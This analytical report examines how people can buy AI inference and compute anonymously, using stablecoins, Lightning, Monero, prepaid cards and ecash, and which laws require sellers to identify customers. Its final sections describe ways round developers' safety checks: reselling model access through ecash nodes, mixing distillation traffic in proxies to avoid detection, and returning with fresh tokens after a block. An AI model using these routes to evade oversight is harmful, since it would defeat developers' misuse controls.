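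Tether freezes coins much more than Circle does. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, by AMLBot, a company that sells compliance tools, counted 7,268 addresses that Tether froze on two blockchains, holding 3.29 billion dollars. It counted 372 addresses and 109 million dollars for Circle, according to CryptoPotato's *Tether Blacklists 7,268 Wallets vs. Circle’s 372*. Circle's figure is uncertain, because *StableAML* (2026) cites other research that puts the USDC total above a billion dollars. AMLBot attributes the difference to Tether's policy of working with police and tracing companies and acting on its own initiative, whereas Circle waits for a court order or sanctions.

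A freeze can be permanent. The security company BlockSec found that in 2025 Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses, removed 383 from its list, and destroyed $698 million in tokens. BlockSec also warns that some holders watch for signs of a coming freeze and move their money before it happens.

The issuer's power to freeze coins is more useful against someone with a large balance than against a person who buys AI inference. In AMLBot's count, the addresses that Tether froze held about 450,000 dollars each on average. Someone who has spent five dollars on harmful requests and has five left is an unlikely target, and freezing the remainder wouldn't undo the answers they already received. Freezing matters more when someone rents machines for weeks, because the issuer might act before the money runs out. It is also less of a check on x402 payments than Tether's record might suggest, since nearly all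 of them use a stablecoin whose issuer freezes less than Tether does.

U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) will require licensed stablecoin issuers to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens, and to have the technical ability to do so. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that a proposed Treasury rule would extend the duty to block illegal payments beyond the issuer's own customers to transfers between third parties.

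Some stablecoins have no freeze function. FATF gives DAI as an example, and suggests that Tether's freezes of Iranian addresses in 2025 may push sanctioned Iranian organisations toward DAI. But most criminals seem to tolerate the risk of a freeze. FATF cites an estimate by the tracing company Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84 per cent of the 154 billion dollars in illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, and attributes their appeal to their steady price, liquidity and ease of transfer abroad. The estimate probably understates the use of more private money, which tracing companies have trouble seeing.

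### Lightning keeps payments off the ledger

The Lightning network, which Cashu mints use, moves bitcoin payments off the public ledger. Two parties open a channel by locking up bitcoin. They can then pay each other any number of times by signing updated agreements on how to split it. The ledger records only the opening of the channel and the final split when they close it.

People without a shared channel can pay through others. Suppose Alice has a channel with Bob, and Bob has one with an AI company. The company picks a secret number and sends Alice a bill for 1,000 sats that contains the secret's hash. Alice promises Bob 1,001 sats if he can produce the secret, and Bob promises the company 1,000 sats on the same condition. The company reveals the secret to Bob to collect its money, and Bob uses it to collect from Alice. He earns 1 sat, and he can't take Alice's money without paying the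 company because he learns the secret only when the company collects from him.

Alice's software wraps the route in layers of encryption, so each participant learns only who comes immediately before and after them. The company sees a payment arrive from Bob's channel but can't tell that it began with Alice. On a longer route, Bob would not know who received the money either. Outsiders can't see the payment or its amount.

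This privacy has weak points. Every participant on the route handles the same hash, so an operator who runs two of them can tell that both handled the same payment. Many phone wallets connect only to their provider, which can then tell when the user pays and how much. With a custodial wallet, a company holds the bitcoin and keeps an account for the user, so it can identify the user and block the account. By contrast, nobody can freeze bitcoin in a channel that the user controls. Bob can refuse to forward Alice's payments or close the channel, but she gets her share of the bitcoin back on the public ledger.

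Lightning suits small purchases because every channel on the route needs enough money on the sending side to forward the payment, and such routes are harder to find for large sums. The default forwarding fee in popular node software is 1 sat plus a tiny percentage of the payment. At 100,000 dollars per bitcoin, one cent is 10 sats, so each forwarder using that default would add 10 per cent to a one-cent purchase. Some forwarders charge less, and a payment to a direct channel partner costs nothing.

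Lightning also has a counterpart to x402, the L402 protocol from the company Lightning Labs. The server answers a request with the code 402, a Lightning bill and an access credential. Paying the bill reveals a secret to the buyer, whose software sends it back with the credential as proof of payment. A seller can let the buyer reuse the credential to avoid billing each request, but the seller can then tell that those requests came from the same customer. According to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*, the payments company Lightspark has also extended the newer Machine Payments Protocol to Lightning.

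Unlike ecash users, Lightning users with their own channels don't have to trust a mint with their money. But they have to keep those channels open and funded, and the opening transaction may be traceable to an exchange that knows their identity.

### Monero hides the ledger's contents

Monero is a cryptocurrency with a public ledger that conceals who paid whom and how much. The payer's software creates a new one-time address for each payment, which only the recipient can recognise. It encrypts the amount and attaches a proof that the payment creates no new money. To hide the source, it groups the earlier payment being spent with others and produces a signature that could have come from any of them. Since 2022 the group has contained 16 payments, and the developers have been working on a version that would include every payment on the ledger.

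Monero's group of 16 gives a weaker guarantee than a blind signature because an investigator may be able to rule out some of the decoys, for example with help from an exchange that knows which payments it made. Monero's advantage is that no issuer holds the money, so nobody can freeze it or steal the reserves.

Monero is poorly suited to paying for individual requests. The network fee is often about a cent or more, and after each payment the recipient must wait roughly twenty minutes to spend the money, as must the payer to spend the change. It would make more sense for a buyer to use Monero to add ten dollars to a balance with a seller, but the seller could then link all the requests paid from that balance.

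Monero is also becoming harder to obtain. Several large exchanges have stopped trading it in Europe, and from 10 July 2027 the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will ban crypto businesses from keeping accounts that use privacy coins like Monero to obscure transactions. This difficulty seems to matter even to skilled criminals, since FATF reports that North Korean hackers use privacy coins only occasionally and often convert stolen funds to USDT before exchanging them for ordinary money.

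### Prepaid cards and their thresholds

A shopper can buy a prepaid card with cash and use it online like any other card. Whoever knows the numbers printed on it can spend the balance. The issuer sees every purchase and can block any of them, but may not know who holds the card.

American identification rules for prepaid cards depend on the kind of card. The 2011 prepaid access rule from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, exempts a general-purpose card from customer identification if it never holds more than 1,000 dollars and nobody can load, spend or withdraw more than that in a day. The exemption doesn't cover cards that allow transfers abroad, transfers to other cardholders or cash reloads. The limit is 2,000 dollars for cards that work only with one merchant or a group of merchants, which would include an AI company's own gift cards. Under 2016 guidance, a bank must identify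 the holder of a card that can be reloaded, but generally not the buyer of one that can't.

The EU's limits are much lower. Its 2018 anti-money-laundering directive lets member states waive identification for a card that stores at most 150 euros. A reloadable card must also work in only one country and have a monthly limit of 150 euros. The waiver doesn't cover online payments over 50 euros, and countries may set stricter rules. The regulation that applies from July 2027 keeps the 150-euro ceiling but ends the waiver for reloadable cards.

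A prepaid card therefore lets someone buy a good deal of inference without giving a name, especially in the United States, but only a little rented computing power. It is also impractical for paying one cent at a time. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee for a card payment at 30 cents, thirty times the price of a one-cent answer. The *SoK* survey adds that card networks authorise every purchase separately, which makes them a poor fit for frequent small payments. Buyers avoid both problems by buying credit in advance, usually through an account with the seller. The seller can also tell from a card's leading digits that it is prepaid, and refuse it.

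### The instruments side by side

The table applies to buyers who hold their own keys and sellers who haven't asked for identification. Fees in sats are based on an assumed price of 100,000 dollars per bitcoin.

| Instrument | Who can identify the payer | What an outsider can trace | Who can freeze it | Practical size limits | Fee on a one-cent payment | Acceptance by AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
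| USDC through x402 | An exchange that supplied the coins | Addresses, amounts and times, except within a batch | Circle | The wallet's balance | Up to 0.1 cent at Coinbase's facilitator | Some model hosts and data services |
| Lightning | An exchange, or sometimes the wallet's provider | Mostly the opening and closing of channels | Nobody, though a partner can close the channel | Money available along the route | From nothing to a few sats; 1 sat is 0.1 cent | A few pay-per-request services |
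| Monero | An exchange, for the purchase of the coins | Very little | Nobody | None in the protocol, but coins are harder to obtain | Often a cent or more | A few sellers, mainly for adding credit |
| Prepaid card | The issuer if it checked; otherwise perhaps the shop | Nothing | The issuer | Without identification: $1,000 in the US; €150, and €50 per online payment, in the EU | About 30 cents | Many sellers that take cards, but some refuse prepaid ones |
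| Ecash | An exchange, for the bitcoin behind the tokens | Nothing from the tokens | Nobody can pick out one person's tokens, but the mint can stop paying everyone | What the user will trust to the mint | Nothing to 1 sat in Cashu's example | Very few, such as sellers on Routstr |

### Who can spend it and who can see it

Stablecoins, ecash and Monero all give the holder direct control of the money, as cash does, but stablecoin payments are publicly visible, while ecash and Monero payments are private. Lightning is nearly as private as ecash and Monero if users run their own wallets, but resembles a bank account if a company runs the wallet for them. Payments with a prepaid card bought with cash are hidden from the public, but the card's issuer can list everything bought with it, though it may not know the buyer's name.

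Rules that treat all cryptocurrency alike can therefore block traceable payments while allowing anonymous ones. If an AI company refused all cryptocurrency to keep out anonymous buyers, it would turn away USDC, which investigators can trace and Circle can freeze, but might still accept a gift card bought with cash. A policy that relied on freezing would reach most stablecoins and custodial Lightning wallets, but not Monero or bitcoin in a user's own Lightning channel. Identity checks at exchanges cover more of these instruments, since people buy most of them there, but how much the checks reveal about later payments varies. They can help link a name to USDC's public transaction record, but for ecash they establish little more than that a customer once bought some bitcoin.

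The GENIUS Act applies to tokens that are recorded on a distributed ledger and that an issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money. A Cashu token backed by bitcoin meets neither condition, so the Act's requirement that issuers be able to freeze tokens would not apply to the mint that issued it.

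## Which rules make sellers of computing power identify their customers?

Paying with ecash or a stablecoin avoids an identity check only if the seller would otherwise have made one. Banks almost everywhere have to identify their customers, but most sellers of compute don't have to. No general US rule requires companies that rent out AI chips or sell answers from a model to ask for a customer's name. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required data centres abroad to investigate whether they supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. China requires cloud companies to identify all their customers. Most other identity checks are the sellers' own choice.

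### The proposal to treat data centres like banks

In October 2023, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks. They were concerned with the most capable AI models, which developers train on thousands of chips at once. American export controls restricted the sale of such chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim saw an advantage in regulating rentals, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and cut the customer off at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it has been shipped.

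Egan and Heim proposed that providers identify only the customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power. The government would set the threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust it as the technology changed. Someone buying ten dollars' worth of inference would fall far below any threshold Egan and Heim had in mind. Providers would also report relevant developments to the government, which would need its own experts to run the scheme. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or customers could rent elsewhere.

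### What the United States proposed in 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a much broader proposal to carry out two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order, signed in January 2021, told Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers to launch attacks. Joe Biden's order on AI, signed in October 2023, told Commerce to also require reports on foreign customers who trained large models.

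The proposal covered American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", including free trials. The term means processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. A company that sold only answers from its own model would probably have fallen outside the definition, because its customers can't install software on its machines. American providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers, which buy capacity under their own accounts and sell it on, identified customers in the same way.

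For each foreign customer, a provider would have collected:

- a name and address, and for a company the people who ultimately owned it
- an email address and telephone number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
- the IP addresses from which the customer used the service, with the time of each use

The provider would have had to verify the customer's identity, decide in advance what to do when it couldn't, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. It would also have had to certify to Commerce each year that its programme met the requirements.

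A customer who paid in ecash would have had no wallet address to record, but would still have had to give a name, because the proposal listed identity and payment as separate items. A rule of this kind applies to the account, so customers can't avoid it by changing how they pay. The payment details would have mattered later, if an investigator found that the name was false.

The AI reports had a separate trigger. If a provider learned that a foreign customer's order could result in a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to identify the customer to Commerce and describe the training. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a sufficiently large cluster of machines. Few companies could have afforded training on that scale in 2024.

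Cloud companies and trade groups objected that the identity checks would burden far more people than they would catch. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would affect Americans as well. Determined hackers could use stolen identities or rent through a front company. Legitimate foreign customers could move to providers outside the United States, where the American government would see even less. Others objected to the collection of so much personal data.

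The objection about false identities is a good argument against the plan to stop hackers, who need only a few cheap servers and can abandon them after a week. It is a weaker argument against the reports on AI training, because a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars over several months deals with sales staff and engineers and would have to keep up a false identity the whole time.

Commerce did not finalise the proposal before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports, but the 2021 order behind the identity checks remained in force. Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal since then, so it imposes no duty on anyone.

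In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Commerce's next step relied on export controls, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers. (The Bureau is often called BIS, as is the unrelated Bank for International Settlements.) According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

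*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the research group IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent computing power equivalent to 670,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

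The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in group D:5. The regulations use that label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule does not directly regulate the renting of chips.

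Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a start-up in London. The start-up belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which a company in Shanghai owns. The start-up counts as Chinese under the rule, and 800 chips exceed the threshold. Anyone who knows this needs a licence to ship the chips, and the Bureau decides on applications case by case. If the start-up belonged to a Chinese citizen who had moved to London and ran the whole business from there, it would not count as Chinese.

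A passport check would not have helped the data centre in either case. The director who signs the contract might be British in the first and Chinese in the second, but the rule depends on who owns the company and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A seller can learn this only from corporate records or the customer's own statements. The process is closer to a bank's check on a corporate customer than to the photo of an ID that AI companies request from individuals.

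If the data centre starts supplying a significant volume to such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must also get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports.

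The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The Bureau considers them less of a threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The Malaysian data centre in the example would need a licence even if it had no customer from London, unless it belonged to an American company that filed these reports.

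A Chinese company that rents a chip in an American data centre may be outside the rule. The Bureau describes the rule as covering data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys a chip and installs it in Virginia does none of these. Other sanctions or export controls could still apply to what the Chinese company does with the chip.

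### How many chips the threshold allows

The rule counts a volume of computing power as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Under the export regulations, a chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length stops chips from scoring higher merely because they use shorter, less precise numbers.

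An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and

989 × 16 = 15,824

With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is almost the same. Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore supply about 758 H100s to companies from the listed countries before it exceeds the threshold. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the limit is 94 full servers. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 334 of them exceed it.

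Training uses only part of a chip's top speed. At an assumed 40 per cent of that speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in about twelve days, but would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. The 2026 rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the AI reports proposed in 2024 would have, but only those from the listed countries.

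The threshold is nevertheless far above the computing power an individual needs for misuse. A single server with eight H100s can run capable, publicly released models. A fraudster or hacker who rents one uses about 1 per cent of the threshold, and someone who pays per request uses even less.

### Due diligence on customers without names

Under the Bureau's text, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This is part of complying with the new control, so the duty seems to support the licence requirement rather than separately require sellers to identify every customer. A data centre with only 500 H100s and no links to others can't exceed the threshold, whoever its customers are.

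Larger sellers have more to prove, but they may not need to identify every customer. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to customers who pay in bearer tokens and give no details. Even if all of these customers secretly worked for a Chinese company, they would be using 600 × 15,824 ≈ 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The data centre could defend this arrangement if it properly identified its remaining customers. If it also rented 200 chips to a known Chinese company, it could no longer rule out a total of 800, which is over the threshold. If it rented 3,000 chips anonymously, it could not show that it was complying.

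This reasoning assumes that the data centre has to add its customers' computing power together. The Bureau's text isn't entirely clear on this, since it refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to power for "an entity". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider using separate machines for customers from the listed countries, which suggests that the firm expects those customers to be counted together. If the Bureau counts each customer separately, 95 unrelated Chinese companies could each rent a server of eight H100s without triggering the rule.

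An operator can't stay under the threshold just by spreading customers over several buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and copy data as though they were one. But the threshold applies to what data centres supply, so a company that rents moderate amounts from several unconnected sellers may exceed 12 million TPP in total without any seller exceeding it or knowing that the company has. Only a regulator that received reports from all the sellers could see the total, and the rule does not appear to create a general reporting requirement of that kind.

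The rule's 12-million threshold leaves out small sales, even though the rule has no *de minimis* level. In export law, a *de minimis* provision exempts foreign products that contain only a little American technology, whatever the size of the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters can't use this exemption here, so a foreign-made server with controlled American chips inside it remains subject to the rule.

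The rule applies only to sellers with "knowledge", but US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. The authorities can infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. In long-standing guidance, the Bureau tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving information. Its warning signs include a customer who is willing to pay cash for a very expensive item that people normally buy on credit.

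Two sellers might both accept ecash without requiring customers to identify themselves. One sells model answers to thousands of people who spend a few dollars each. Some of them may work for Chinese companies, but the seller has no reason to think that such companies are using hundreds of chips in total. The other rents 800 H100s for two months to a single customer who pays in bearer tokens, connects mostly from Chinese networks and refuses to name the company behind the order. Such a large anonymous order is suspicious partly because honest companies seldom place one. The second seller would find it very hard to deny knowing of a high probability that a Chinese company was using the chips.

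Buyers are also unlikely to pay for such an order with ecash, because they would have to trust a mint with a large sum. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 760 H100s cost about $36,500 a day, or more than $1 million a month. The rule therefore applies mainly to purchases so large that the most private payments are least practical, and doesn't cover the small purchases for which those payments work well.

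For large companies, hiding who owns the customer is more useful than hiding the payment. A front company can pay by ordinary bank transfer, pass its bank's checks and still conceal that it is acting for someone else. The rule is meant to address this by covering computing power supplied indirectly and computing power supplied "for" a company as well as to it. Its success will depend on how far sellers investigate who is behind the named customer, and on whether the Bureau has enough staff to check the sellers. The Bureau is also relying on other governments, and Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

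The details could still change. This is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the Bureau collects comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres in particular.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule affects rented computing power by controlling the chips that supply it. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau authority over remote access itself. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the current statute refers to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and that the bill would add remote access to that list where national security requires it.

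The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 with support from both parties. A Senate version was still waiting for a vote at the end of July. An earlier bill, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate, but Freshfields thought this one had a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. The November rule may have made the bill less urgent, but it may also have given supporters a new reason to pass it, because a clear statute would make rules on remote access harder to challenge in court.

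The Senate and House versions cover different services, which matters for anyone selling AI without identifying buyers. According to IAPS, the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, the same category as the 2024 proposal. It would cover a customer who rents bare machines to train a model, but not one who trains the same model through a managed service, where the provider runs the machines. IAPS recommends adding managed services. The House text is broader and appears to include finished software delivered over the internet, which would allow the Bureau to control who may use an American AI model.

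The Senate text also covers a wider group than the November rule. It includes governments, companies located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and any person subject to those countries' jurisdiction. The November rule's headquarters test makes sense only for companies. Under the Senate's definition, the Bureau could also write a rule covering individuals, such as a researcher in Beijing who rents a server for herself.

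Neither version would require sellers to identify anyone as soon as it became law, because the Bureau would first have to decide which items, countries and uses to control. But sellers would find it hard to obey a rule about individuals without checking individuals, and if the rule had no threshold, it would apply to small purchases too.

IAPS describes a case involving Anthropic that suggests how restrictive such a power could be. The Secretary of Commerce wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on existing controls over military and intelligence uses, and IAPS considers it unclear whether these cover people who only use a model online. Anthropic shut down access to the models. To keep serving Americans under such an order, a company would need to know each user's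 nationality, which an email address and a card number don't establish.

### What sellers check by choice

Without a legal duty to identify customers, companies decide whom to check. OpenAI and Anthropic verify identity only for certain models, features or uses, so many customers may never have to prove who they are.

Anthropic also has an ownership test. In September 2025 it announced that it would not serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. This resembles the test in the November rule, but it is a term of Anthropic's contracts and applies however much a customer buys. It has the same weakness, since a customer who signs up with an email address and a card has not shown Anthropic who owns the business.

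The large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, base their checks more on how much computing power a customer wants. A new customer generally gives an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. New accounts typically start with little or no allowance for the most powerful AI chips, and customers who want more have to request it. The company can then review the account's history or ask about the customer's plans. Very large orders involve a negotiated contract with a named company.

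These checks have a commercial purpose. Clouds usually charge after the customer has used the machines, so they need to know who owes them money, and fraudsters have used stolen cards to run up large bills mining cryptocurrency. A bearer payment made in advance removes this risk, because the seller already has the money and no cardholder can reverse the charge. A seller with no legal duty to identify customers then has much less reason to do so. Sellers of inference who accept ecash may skip the checks for this reason rather than out of indifference to crime.

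US sanctions prohibit American sellers from dealing with listed people and organisations, however the customer pays, and the Treasury can fine a seller that didn't know its customer was listed. Sanctions law doesn't require sellers to check a cloud customer's identity, but a seller who doesn't check risks a fine on every sale. Many sellers will accept that risk for a five-dollar purchase of inference.

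### Europe, Britain, China and India

The European Union has no general law that requires cloud companies to identify the people who rent their machines. The AI Act puts duties on those who develop and deploy AI systems, including special duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it does not require sellers of computing power to check who is training models on their machines. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud providers to protect their systems and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, another EU regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data about a subscriber. The provider must hand over the data it has, but the regulation doesn't require it to collect subscribers' names.

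Britain's position is similar. Its anti-money-laundering rules cover banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, not data centres, and its sanctions apply to sellers of compute as they do to everyone else. A cybersecurity bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would tighten supervision of data centres' security and resilience, but it does not address their customers' identities.

Of the major AI powers, China has the broadest duty to identify customers. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires internet companies to obtain real identity information from customers before providing services such as server hosting and cloud computing, and to refuse customers who won't give it. Separate rules from 2023 on synthetic media require companies whose AI generates text, images or sound to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number registered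 to a named person. The purposes of these duties include preventing fraud and controlling what people publish, so they apply regardless of how much computing power the customer buys.

India, a democracy, also imposes such a duty. In 2022 its computer emergency response team ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, their reasons for hiring the service and the IP addresses they used. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Several foreign VPN providers responded by removing their servers from India. Critics of the 2024 American proposal predicted that it would likewise drive business abroad.

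These differences limit what any one country can achieve. Most sellers in the United States and Europe are not required to ask for a buyer's name, so an American who wants to withhold it does not need to find a lawless country. If Congress or the Commerce Department created a general requirement, that buyer could turn to European sellers. A Chinese buyer faces a stricter rule at home but can try foreign sellers, subject to their own restrictions on China.

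The table sets out the position in early December 2026. It leaves out sanctions, which apply to all American, European and British sellers.

| Seller | Legal duty to identify customers | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter of advanced American-controlled chips | Must investigate the buyer, and whether the data centre will serve companies from the listed countries above the threshold | Large sales normally involve a named company and a contract |
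| Data centre outside the US that could exceed 12,000,000 TPP for such companies | Must investigate customers' ownership, and needs a licence to exceed the threshold | Varies; large customers usually sign contracts |
| Smaller, unlinked data centre outside the US | None under the US rule; local law may impose one | Varies from company checks to none |
| Cloud company renting out machines in the US | No general duty; the 2024 proposal never took effect | Phone number and card, limits on AI chips for new accounts, closer checks on large orders |
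| OpenAI or Anthropic, selling inference | No general duty in the US | Identity checks for certain models, features or uses; Anthropic also excludes majority-Chinese-owned companies |
| Reseller of inference, or host of published models | No general duty in the US, EU or UK | Often an email address and a payment; some sellers require only the payment |
| Cloud company in the EU or UK | No general duty | Similar to US clouds |
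| Cloud company or public AI service in China | Must obtain real identity information | Little left to choose |
| Cloud company in India | Must record validated names, addresses and purposes | May ask for more, such as company documents |

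## What AI services can be bought without identification?

Most sellers of compute have no legal duty to ask customers for their names, so some don't. Those that don't ask mostly sell small things, such as an answer from a model, a web search or an hour on a server.

Hosted inference is best suited to anonymous sale because a request lasts seconds, costs about a cent, and gives the buyer no control over the seller's machine. Data and tool services work in much the same way. An AI agent might pay a fraction of a cent to search the web, get market prices, or send an email.

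General servers (ordinary computers without AI chips) are riskier to rent to strangers because the customer can install any software on them. If that software sends spam or attacks other machines, the seller gets the complaints. These servers are too slow for large models, but they can host an AI agent that calls a model elsewhere. The documentation for *paygress-cli 0.1.9* describes a marketplace where buyers pay for computing time in ecash without signing up. The version number suggests the software is at an early stage, and its existence doesn't show that many machines are on offer.

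Rented AI chips cost the most. A buyer needs them to train a model, or to run a large one without sending questions to anybody else.

### How Routstr sells an answer

Routstr is open-source software that lets people sell inference for ecash. Each seller runs a node, a server between the buyer and a model. Sellers advertise their nodes on Nostr, an open network for publishing signed messages, so no company decides who may sell.

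A purchase works like this:

1. The buyer's software looks for a node that offers the desired model. A tool described in *Announcing Routstrd* picks the cheapest node and switches to the next if that one fails.
2. The software sends the question with an ecash token attached. In the simplest arrangement, the token takes the place of the account key that normally shows who is paying.
3. The node redeems the token at the mint and records its value as a balance.
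4. The node passes the question to the model and gets an answer. It works out the cost from the model's price and the amount of text, and converts dollars to sats.
5. The node deducts the cost and returns the answer. The buyer can spend the remaining balance on more questions or withdraw it as fresh ecash.

Suppose the model costs five dollars per million tokens of text and the buyer attaches 64 sats. If the question and answer come to 2,000 tokens of text, the price is one cent, or 10 sats at 100,000 dollars per bitcoin. The node owes the buyer 54 sats, which the mint can issue as tokens of 32, 16, 4 and 2. The buyer has to overpay at first because nobody knows how long the answer will be.

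When Routstr's developers described the system on Cashu's blog, nodes kept a buyer's change as a balance, which let them link the buyer's questions to each other. The developers planned to return change with every answer instead. Owlrun's *Pay-per-prompt AI* describes a similar market, still in public testing, that returns change with the answer. Owlrun charges at least 2 sats per request, one for the owner of the chips and one for the gateway that passes on the question. Its API currently requires a key as well as ecash, although Owlrun advertises a service without accounts or keys.

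These markets are tiny. *Announcing Routstrd* reports eight or nine Routstr nodes. The model in Owlrun's examples is very small by current standards, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). A buyer who wants the most capable models will usually need a node that gets them from somebody else.

### Where the models come from

A node's operator can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or open an account with a company such as OpenAI and resell access to it. OpenSats, a charity that funds Routstr, describes both as ways for operators to earn money. The sample set-up on Cashu's blog resells access, forwarding requests to OpenAI under the operator's own key.

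OpenAI's terms don't allow this kind of trade. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to resell or lease access to their accounts and holds them responsible for all activity under them. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, prohibit reselling its services without express approval, and its *K12 terms* contain the same clause. Companies can still build products on these models and offer them to their own users, but a node that adds only a way to pay to the model is much closer to resale.

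When an operator resells a model, the developer's identified customer is the operator, not the people using the service. Identity checks don't necessarily solve this. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) points out that OpenAI's check verifies the organisation that holds the account, not its individual users. An operator could pass the check with a genuine passport and then serve a thousand people whose names it doesn't know.

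### What the developer can still control

Every request to a resold model still reaches the developer, who can refuse to answer it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes software that sorts requests by risk. OpenAI may withhold an answer while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them, the user gets no answer. These checks work equally well whether the user paid by card or in ecash.

Resale makes it harder to assess one person's requests together. Twenty questions may each look harmless but reveal a plan when one person asks them all. If they arrive through a busy node, they are mixed with questions from the node's other users. Anthropic found that one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect.

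Developers have a partial remedy that doesn't require users' names. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each user and need not contain personal information. If a user breaks the rules, OpenAI can block that user's code without blocking the business's other users. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers of its gateway, which passes requests to several developers, can send such codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

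OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and they don't work well with bearer payments. A Routstr node could give each balance its own code, but a blocked buyer could return with a new token and get a new code. OpenAI tells its customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, but a seller without accounts has no obvious way to do that.

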